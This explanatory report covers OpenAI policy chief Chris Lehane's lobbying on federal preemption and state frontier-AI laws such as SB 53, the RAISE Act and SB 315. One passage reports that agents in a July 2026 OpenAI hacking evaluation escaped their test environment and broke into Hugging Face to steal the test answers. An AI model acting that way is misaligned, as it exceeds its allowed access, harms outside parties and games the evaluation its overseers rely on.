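# Chris Lehane and OpenAI's campaign on state and federal AI law

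## Lehane's role at OpenAI and the 2025 requests to override state AI laws

Chris Lehane is chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and runs its political strategy. In the 1990s he worked in the Clinton White House as a special assistant counsel to the president and as press secretary to Vice President Al Gore. According to Coinbase's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he then co-founded a consultancy, led policy and communications at the home-rental company Airbnb from 2015 to 2022, and spent two years as chief strategy officer of Haun Ventures, a venture capital firm focused on cryptocurrency. He joined the board of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in July 2024. Shareholders re-elected him in June 2026 for a term that runs to the 2027 annual meeting, according to a summary of the company's filing in Guavy's *Coinbase Shareholders Elect New Board Amid Stability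 and Continuity* (2026). He also helped set up Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

Lehane advised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a consultant when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He joined the staff in early 2024 and by August had replaced Anna Makanju as head of global policy (Lapowsky, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*). His office lobbies Congress, the White House and state legislatures and publishes the company's policy proposals. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025, his first full year there, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by critics. In September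 2026 the team hired three people for state policy alone (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Lehane also ran OpenAI's communications temporarily for most of 2026, until the company hired Jill Hazelbaker from Uber to start in early December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*).

### Who can override a state law

Much of Lehane's public work at OpenAI concerns whether the federal government or the states should regulate the most capable AI systems. Congress has passed no general AI law, and states have begun to pass their own. Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The doctrine rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts federal law above state law where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by saying in a statute that states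 may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once.

A president generally cannot override state AI laws alone. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and an agency can override state law only as far as Congress has authorized. A company that wants state AI laws overridden therefore needs Congress to pass a new law, or at least an existing statute that an agency can rely on.

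OpenAI had taken a position on state AI laws before Lehane held the policy job. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. These are among the most capable AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The bill would have required developers to write safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The state attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that national security belongs with federal agencies, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers and founders might leave California. He proposed a narrower role for states,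 covering matters like deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centers and power plants. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Lehane's doing. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it opposed SB 1047 before he officially took on the policy role. That fits the dates, since the New York Times broke the news of his appointment nine days after Kwon's letter, in a story relayed by Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024). But he had been on the staff since April, so the timing is weaker evidence than the company implies. Some employees disagreed with OpenAI's position and signed an open letter supporting the bill, and Kwon told staff they should feel free to sign it.

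### The March 2025 exchange

Testifying before Congress in May 2023, Altman called for a federal licensing agency and independent audits, far more regulation than SB 1047 contained. By early 2025 the mood in Washington had changed, as Lehane readily acknowledged. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, he says, "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity."

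That February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 8,700 submissions, and both Google and OpenAI asked for federal preemption, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's submission, which was sent on 13 March and listed preemption first.

Lehane proposed a trade. A company would work voluntarily with a federal body in the Commerce Department, which would serve as a single "front door" to government, and the company would keep officials informed about the capabilities and risks of its models. He suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute for this role. The administration later turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models by agreement with their developers.

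In return, the company would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for any information it shared. It would also get liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's only example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which had been vetoed six months earlier. In an interview about the proposal, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), he said more bluntly that cooperating companies should not have to "go through the state stuff", which he thought would be nowhere near as good as the federal version.

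A company that declined to take part would have broken no federal rule, since the scheme was "purely voluntary and optional". It would have remained subject to ordinary liability law and to any frontier-safety laws the states passed. Such state laws were not much of a threat in March 2025, because none was yet in force.

A bigger flaw in Lehane's 2025 proposal is that a company would qualify for relief by taking part in testing, regardless of how its model performed. Representative Sam Liccardo of California has since proposed a bill that adds a performance condition. Under his plan, a model would qualify for preemption for one category of risk at a time, and only if it met or beat what CAISI had identified as the industry's best practice in that category. A developer with a poorly secured model could cooperate fully with CAISI and still have to answer to state law.

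### Patchwork, China and federal expertise

The industry calls differing state AI rules a "patchwork", and Lehane put the number of AI bills in state legislatures at 781 "and counting". Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, gave a slightly lower count, 741, from the R Street Institute, a think tank. Meyer was scathing about other parts of the submission but accepted this one. Many of the bills overlapped (Texas and California each had one on discrimination by AI systems), and companies had good reason to fear the cost of complying with all of them.

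Still, the number of bills is weaker evidence than it seems, because pending bills have no legal force. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), a sympathetic commentary, suggested that preemption could eliminate all of them at once. But the bills dealt with everything from deepfakes to biased software, while the relief Lehane spelled out covered frontier model security, so it would have left most of them in place. The states have been fairly restrained on frontier models in particular. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed and more moderate ones became law. It treats the states as test beds from which Congress should learn.

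As Meyer pointed out, Lehane's framework would not have set any rules to replace the state laws. The usual argument for preemption, that one rule is better than fifty, therefore doesn't support it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has said he is puzzled by the idea of preemption without a federal standard, and the submission seems to offer no good answer. The legal commentary *Algorithmic Supremacy* adds that state legislatures respond to new problems faster than Congress does, and that states can learn from each other's successes and failures. A long freeze would stop that learning and leave states badly prepared when it ended. None of this makes fifty different frontier-safety laws a good outcome, but an industry asking for a single rule should specify what it would be.

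Lehane's main argument was about competition with China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the American lead was narrow. He argued that state laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. That is probably true, but it is just as true of federal law, so the argument also counts against a national safety standard and against regulation in general. Lehane gave no example of a state law that had set an American lab back, writing only that such laws "could" impose burdens that "may" hinder competitiveness. Meyer noticed that the same document also used China to justify a copyright exemption and more government use of AI.

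The argument from federal expertise is better. Kwon argued in 2024 that the few people who understand weapons risks work in federal agencies, and that states trying to hire their own would spread them thinner. Some of what those agencies know is also classified, so state regulators can't see it. But in March 2025 the AI Safety Institute, which Lehane wanted to build on, was losing its expertise. According to Meyer, the Trump administration had gutted it with mass firings. Much safety regulation also doesn't depend on classified information. For example, a state can require a developer to write a safety plan and follow it.

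Lehane also told Axios that state laws are based on the assumption that AI "is like social media", whereas OpenAI thinks of it as closer to electricity. This is an odd comparison for someone who wants states to step back from regulating AI, because state utility commissions set the rates that most American households pay for power.

### The moratorium vote and the executive order

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Unlike Lehane's proposed trade, the moratorium would have held off state laws without asking companies for anything in return, even voluntary testing. The vote showed little appetite in either party for overriding state laws without replacing them, though it was not quite a test of support for his proposal. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) noted in *Trump Administration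 Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* that efforts to attach a moratorium to must-pass legislation had failed by December.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws himself, announcing on social media on 8 December that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week. Lawyers promptly found a problem in OpenAI's March submission. Lehane had included a footnote on page 6, at the end of the passage about the federal "front door". Footnote 5 reads in full: "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress."

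*OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (National Law Review, 2025) called this a concession that no president can displace state statutes by order. States that sued over the order could quote the footnote to show that one of the companies with the most to gain had said in an official filing that only Congress could grant what it wanted. That would embarrass OpenAI but have limited legal weight, because judges decide preemption from the Constitution and the statutes, and a company's reading of either does not bind them. The footnote is also correct as a general statement of the law, which is presumably why OpenAI included it. It makes the March request more candid than some critics allowed, since Lehane was asking the White House to back something he knew it could not deliver alone.

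The order Trump signed on 11 December avoided the difficulty. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described it as the culmination of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But VanDruff and Gorecki wrote in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that the order "does not itself preempt state laws". Trump instead told federal agencies, including the Justice and Commerce departments, to identify and challenge state AI laws he considered onerous. As an analysis in Lawfare explained, he also tied federal money, including broadband funds with no traditional link to AI, to how states regulate AI. The footnote is a weaker objection to such an order, because suing a state or withholding a grant is different from declaring its law void.

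The law firm Goodwin (2025) doubted that the administration could do by executive action what it had failed to do through Congress. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to proceed as though states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that state lawmakers from both parties had said they would do so.

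By this time Lehane was also developing a second approach, which he would later call "reverse federalism". OpenAI (2025) had taken an early step toward it in August 2025, in a letter urging Newsom to bring California's rules into line with federal and international ones. In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, a Fox News op-ed published on 13 February 2026, Lehane (2026) again argued for national rules, proposing that Washington set "one clear national standard" for the most powerful systems. States would keep responsibility for consumer protection, civil rights, and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. He praised the new frontier-safety laws in California and New York for moving toward alignment with a national standard.

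Some of the op-ed is hard to reconcile with the history. Lehane wrote that states acting alone are often forced to rely on liability, punishing companies after the harm is done. But SB 1047, which OpenAI fought in 2024 and named in 2025 as an example of what it wanted preempted, would have required safety protocols in advance. Lehane also compared AI to cars, which federal law requires to have seatbelts and airbags, and to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed while he worked in the White House and which both removed state barriers and imposed duties on phone companies. Both precedents involve binding federal law, whereas the federal testing he cited as prevention already at work was CAISI's, in which developers take part by agreement. He did not ask Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory until later in the year, in *The AI policy window is open. We need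 to act* (Lehane, 2026).

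## The August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom and the passage of SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener used their recommendations to expand his second bill, SB 53. The Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the expanded bill was in the Assembly when Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August.

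At that stage the bill applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue above $100 million. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), these developers would have had to publish a safety protocol explaining how they tested for catastrophic risks and reduced them, and a risk report with each new model. They would have had 15 days to tell the state attorney general about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat was imminent. Employees and contractors who reported dangers would have had legal protection. From 2030, outside auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their own protocols.

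The committee called this a "light-touch" approach, which seems fair because the state would make developers publish their own safety plans without prescribing the contents.

### What Lehane asked for

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) referred to requirements "being contemplated in California" without naming SB 53. He mainly asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. This kind of rule is known as deemed compliance, because it treats a company as obeying one law if it has joined another framework.

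A developer would have qualified by signing either the Code or a CAISI agreement, whatever it did afterward. OpenAI could expect to qualify both ways, since it had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code and had already committed to testing with CAISI. Lehane also wrote of "integrating the provisions" of the Code and of CAISI agreements into a state compliance pathway, which could mean a narrower arrangement in which California checked one provision against another. However, his request included no such check.

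He also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily, and warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can sue over the quality of the study, and many Californians blame the law for the state's housing shortage.

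Lehane again warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, and he argued, as Kwon had in 2024, that states lack the expertise for the most sensitive testing. He also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. He ended by saying that OpenAI would consider being the first to sign a "California Approach" that reinforced the existing frameworks.

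OpenAI published a web post about the letter the next day, and people have since confused the two. The word "patchwork", the figure of 1,000 state bills and the explanation that CEQA made it "dramatically harder to build housing" all come from the post (OpenAI, 2025). The post also says that large firms can absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot", a remark that *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributed to the letter. Lehane put the EU Code first in the letter, whereas the post put federal agreements first and described global standards as emerging "by virtue of US leadership", even though the EU Code was written in Brussels.

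### One incident under each system

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies as a result. The table compares the developer's duties under the final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with those under Lehane's proposal, which would have left only the Code's chapter on safety and security (European Commission, 2025).

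| | SB 53 as enacted | Lehane's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the developer tell? | California's Office of Emergency Services, plus an authority such as the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in Europe; nobody in California |
| How soon? | Within 15 days of discovering the incident, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Within 10 days of learning that the model was involved in the death |
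| Who can enforce the duty? | Only the California attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission, from 2 August 2026; nobody in California |
| What does the public see? | The developer's safety framework and model reports, and from 2027 a yearly anonymized summary of incidents; the incident report itself stays confidential | Summaries of the framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks; no duty to publish anything about the incident |

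In this comparison, the European regulator would hear about an incident sooner and learn more than California would, which Lehane's critics might not expect. California accepts a "short and plain statement" of what happened, while a signatory to the Code must describe the chain of events and the harm, and later supply a root cause analysis. The Code's deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

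But California would have lost its own right to any of this, and its attorney general could not have acted on a late or false report to Brussels. A signatory would also have had no enforcer in California or the EU for seven months. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were not due to begin until 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

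The federal route would have been even looser. Lehane described OpenAI's own commitment to CAISI as covering evaluations of "national security-related capabilities". He proposed no minimum terms for such agreements, so a developer could have qualified with one that did not cover incidents.

An incident in July 2026 tested the two systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when the agents escaped their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but only if they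 do so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The Code's five-day rule, by contrast, expressly includes cyberattacks. So for the most serious incident of this kind so far, the framework Lehane preferred was stricter on paper than California's law, partly because legislators narrowed SB 53 after his letter. The July 2025 version covered a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", even if no one was injured, and might well have covered the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

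### Harmonization or substitution

Lehane called his proposal harmonization, but *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack essay by nomadsvagabonds (2025), objected that it was substitution. When governments harmonize rules, they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, a company that joins one framework no longer answers to the other. Critics call this arrangement a "safe harbor," a phrase that does not appear in the letter. Several other passages that the essay presents as quotations are not in the letter either, including one about recognizing "compliance" with outside frameworks. Lehane's request was broader, because he asked for companies to be recognized simply for signing. The essay is still right about substitution, since a company that signed would have had no obligations to California.

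The essay also objects that the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a developer that declines to sign must show compliance in some other way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The objection is much stronger against the federal route, which had no binding law behind it. CAISI's tests may also involve classified material, so the public might never learn the results.

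Neither framework offered much to whistleblowers. The Code lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Under SB 53, by contrast, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

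Lehane's concern for startups was mostly out of date when he expressed it. The Assembly committee had proposed the $100 million revenue threshold in July to spare smaller companies, and few startups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. His comparison to CEQA was worse, because SB 53 gave no agency the power to delay a model while it studied the risks and gave competitors and neighbors no right to sue. Lehane also wrote about small developers leaving California, which some critics read as a threat that OpenAI itself might leave, though the letter did not say that.

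There is a case for avoiding duplication, because a developer dealing with a serious incident would have to write two reports with different contents and deadlines in the same few days, and the two regulators might define the incident differently. But California could have solved most of this by accepting a copy of the European report. In other respects, the requirements overlapped less than Lehane implied. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, noted that companies make their EU disclosures privately to an agency, whereas SB 53 requires less detailed public ones.

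Lehane's argument about expertise was more convincing. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws than California's, agree that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security matters. Even nomadsvagabonds accepts that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats. But SB 53 did not require the state to run such tests, and the final law lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government, whose experts can use them.

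### The amendments and the signing

Legislators cut the bill back within weeks of the letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

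The evidence doesn't support crediting Lehane with these cuts. The committee did not mention his letter. It named the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and said that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups would oppose the bill unless it was amended. Lehane had not asked Newsom to drop the audits or lower the penalty. The $500 million threshold did not help OpenAI, which is large enough that the full law applies to it.

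One provision resembles Lehane's request. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, the state will deem it compliant with the reporting section. The July analysis lists no such provision, so legislators apparently added it that summer, though neither the committee nor Newsom linked it to Lehane.

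The pathway is also much narrower than what Lehane proposed. It covers only incident reporting and excludes the EU Code. A developer gets credit only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and if it falls short, it violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent. These limits make the pathway harmonization, as the safe harbor critique uses the term.

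The Senate approved the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, agreed with part of the argument against duplication, saying that oversight touching on national security involves working jointly with the federal government and that businesses should not face conflicting requirements. But he wanted California to align with federal standards only "if and when" the federal government adopted them, and only if they maintained or exceeded the protections in SB 53.

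OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, but it welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that "we worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonizing state and federal standards. Kwon, who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, later said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only provided comments. Government Technology, however, counted OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents.

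Kwon's description is defensible only in the narrow sense that OpenAI was not on the committee's list of opponents. OpenAI asked to be treated as compliant with the bill because of agreements it was already signing elsewhere, which amounts to asking not to be bound by the bill. Lehane's claim is harder to judge. The federal pathway is an improvement by his standards, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI secured it.

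### The Encode subpoenas

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, found Lehane's claim laughable. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had co-sponsored SB 53. In early August, around the time of the letter, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. He kept most of the story to himself until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want the fight to distract from the bill, he told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

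OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. Kwon replied that Encode's support for Musk and its undisclosed funding raised legitimate questions about whether the group was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said the process server had phoned ahead to arrange a time.

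Kwon also published the list of requests, which *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary by thezvi, reprints in full. The seventh was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon defended "all" as standard language that lawyers expect to narrow in negotiation. That may explain why the request was so broad, but not why OpenAI needed it. Other requests already covered Encode's funders and any coordination with Musk over OpenAI, so the seventh mainly added Encode's work on the bill, including private messages with legislators, while the legislature was still debating it. Encode refused to hand anything over. Critics of the requests included Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

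None of these accounts shows that Lehane had any part in the subpoenas. Kwon responded on OpenAI's behalf, and Calvin criticized Lehane over the LinkedIn post. Thezvi's commentary calls the suspicion of a hidden Musk network typical of Lehane, but offers no evidence that he ordered the subpoenas or knew about them.

### The February 2026 complaint

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said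 the company had released this one without them.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. Calvin replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

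The ambiguity matters legally because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about a framework if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised. If California had adopted Lehane's proposal, the question would probably never have arisen under state law, because OpenAI had signed the EU Code. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

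## The 2026 campaign for matching state laws

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had spent more than a year asking Washington to override state AI laws, but Congress had not done so. In May, Lehane described his alternative, "reverse federalism", in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. OpenAI would lobby large states to pass similar safety laws for frontier models that "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". California and New York already had such laws, and Illinois was next.

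Lehane said it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and get a federal law. But Congress was deadlocked, and he expected big Democratic-led states to act regardless. He said the question in those states was "what kind" of regulations they would adopt.

The plan relies on developers usually offering the same model across the country, so a safety framework written for California also describes what they do in Texas. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Few developers would give that up to avoid writing a framework. But a fourth state can still pass a stricter law, which developers would then have to follow. Only preemption can stop that, which helps explain why Lehane still wants it.

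Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, dislikes the name. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He has a point, since Congress has often copied laws that states tried first. It is more unusual for a company subject to the laws to coordinate the copying, though Lehane cites a precedent for that.

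### The privacy precedent

Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on data privacy. Technology lobbyists secured nearly identical privacy laws in many states while Congress debated a federal one and never passed it. This was a success for the industry, but privacy advocates saw the laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

Lehane replied that OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because government oversight gives the public confidence in the technology. Some of the rules are relatively strong, as in Illinois. But like the privacy laws, the AI laws leave enforcement to state attorneys general and give people harmed by a model no new right to sue, which is what privacy advocates objected to most. The privacy laws also never led to a federal law. If companies find the states' rules tolerable, they have less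 reason to push Congress for anything better, and a standard that Lehane presents as a step toward national legislation could become a substitute for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was the second of the three laws. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered it down, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's. Revolving Door Project makes the same charge about both states. Lehane said that OpenAI had had particular success working through the two governors, who worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict.

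The lobbying probably worked, since both Lehane and a critic of his say it did, although Lehane has an obvious incentive to take credit. The evidence is stronger for New York than for California. Newsom's spokesperson said that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's AI decisions and that any suggestion otherwise was false, while Hochul's office did not comment.

The amended RAISE Act still differs from California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it triples the maximum penalty for repeat violations. But it has no whistleblower protections, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

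In Illinois, OpenAI first backed SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability. This fit poorly with Lehane's talk of strong rules, because the possibility of being sued gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no legislator thought to list, and limiting liability weakens that reason. OpenAI then dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315 in mid-May. Its rival Anthropic also supported SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

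SB 315 is the first US law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

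Such an auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, but the company writes most of them itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Even so, California's legislators had removed a very similar audit from SB 53 a year earlier. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised. OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" to him, but its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

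The table compares the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
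| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Liability | Little new liability, though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Little new liability | No new right for private parties to sue |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

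The laws share a template, but they match less closely than Lehane's description implies. A company operating in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each rule, which in practice means Illinois's audits and the 72-hour deadline. Each new state law can raise the minimum that companies must meet, which is good for safety advocates and a problem for OpenAI.

In a July 2026 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane listed the elements that other states should copy: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that additions would bring "policy creep", and that states should not carry out highly technical reviews or make national security decisions for the whole country. The list omits whistleblower protections, which he included in his list for Congress. By treating audits as essential,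 he also implied that California and New York should strengthen their laws.

All three laws let the state accept compliance with a substantially equivalent federal standard instead of its own. Illinois can do so only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Developers therefore could not use a weaker standard from a federal agency to avoid the Illinois audits, though Congress could still preempt the audit requirement.

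OpenAI's state campaign also covers child safety, which Lehane suggested might get more emphasis in Republican-led states. In California, the company backed a ballot measure on child safety and later supported a bill, SB 1119. The main objection to the ballot measure is that a company that helps write one can protect its preferred rules from legislators who might want to tighten them. California's legislature generally cannot amend a law passed by voters unless the voters agree or the measure itself permits it. A bill raises less concern about this because the legislature can change it the following year, but critics of OpenAI's lobbying would still ask who wrote the text.

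### The June 2026 federal blueprint

OpenAI set out the federal half of the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June. In it, OpenAI asks Congress to apply nationally the duties that the states developed. Developers would have to evaluate frontier models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, disclose serious incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have to secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and protect whistleblowers. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", though the blueprint specifies no amounts.

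With this framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". These would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which OpenAI holds up as models. States would keep their powers over matters such as youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.

CAISI, the federal testing body, would become a permanent agency with its own funding. Once it had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

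This gives Congress a reason to fund CAISI properly and protects developers against endless delay. But if the agency were underfunded, the testing requirement would be meaningless. Even if CAISI finished on time and found a model dangerous, the developer could still release it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reprints a comment that it is unclear what should happen then. It seems that the company would have to explain itself in public, and that federal agencies would refuse to use models that had not been evaluated at all.

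OpenAI also proposed regular assessments by CAISI-certified outsiders, mainly to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. None of the three state laws has a comparable program, so the blueprint would do more than make state rules federal.

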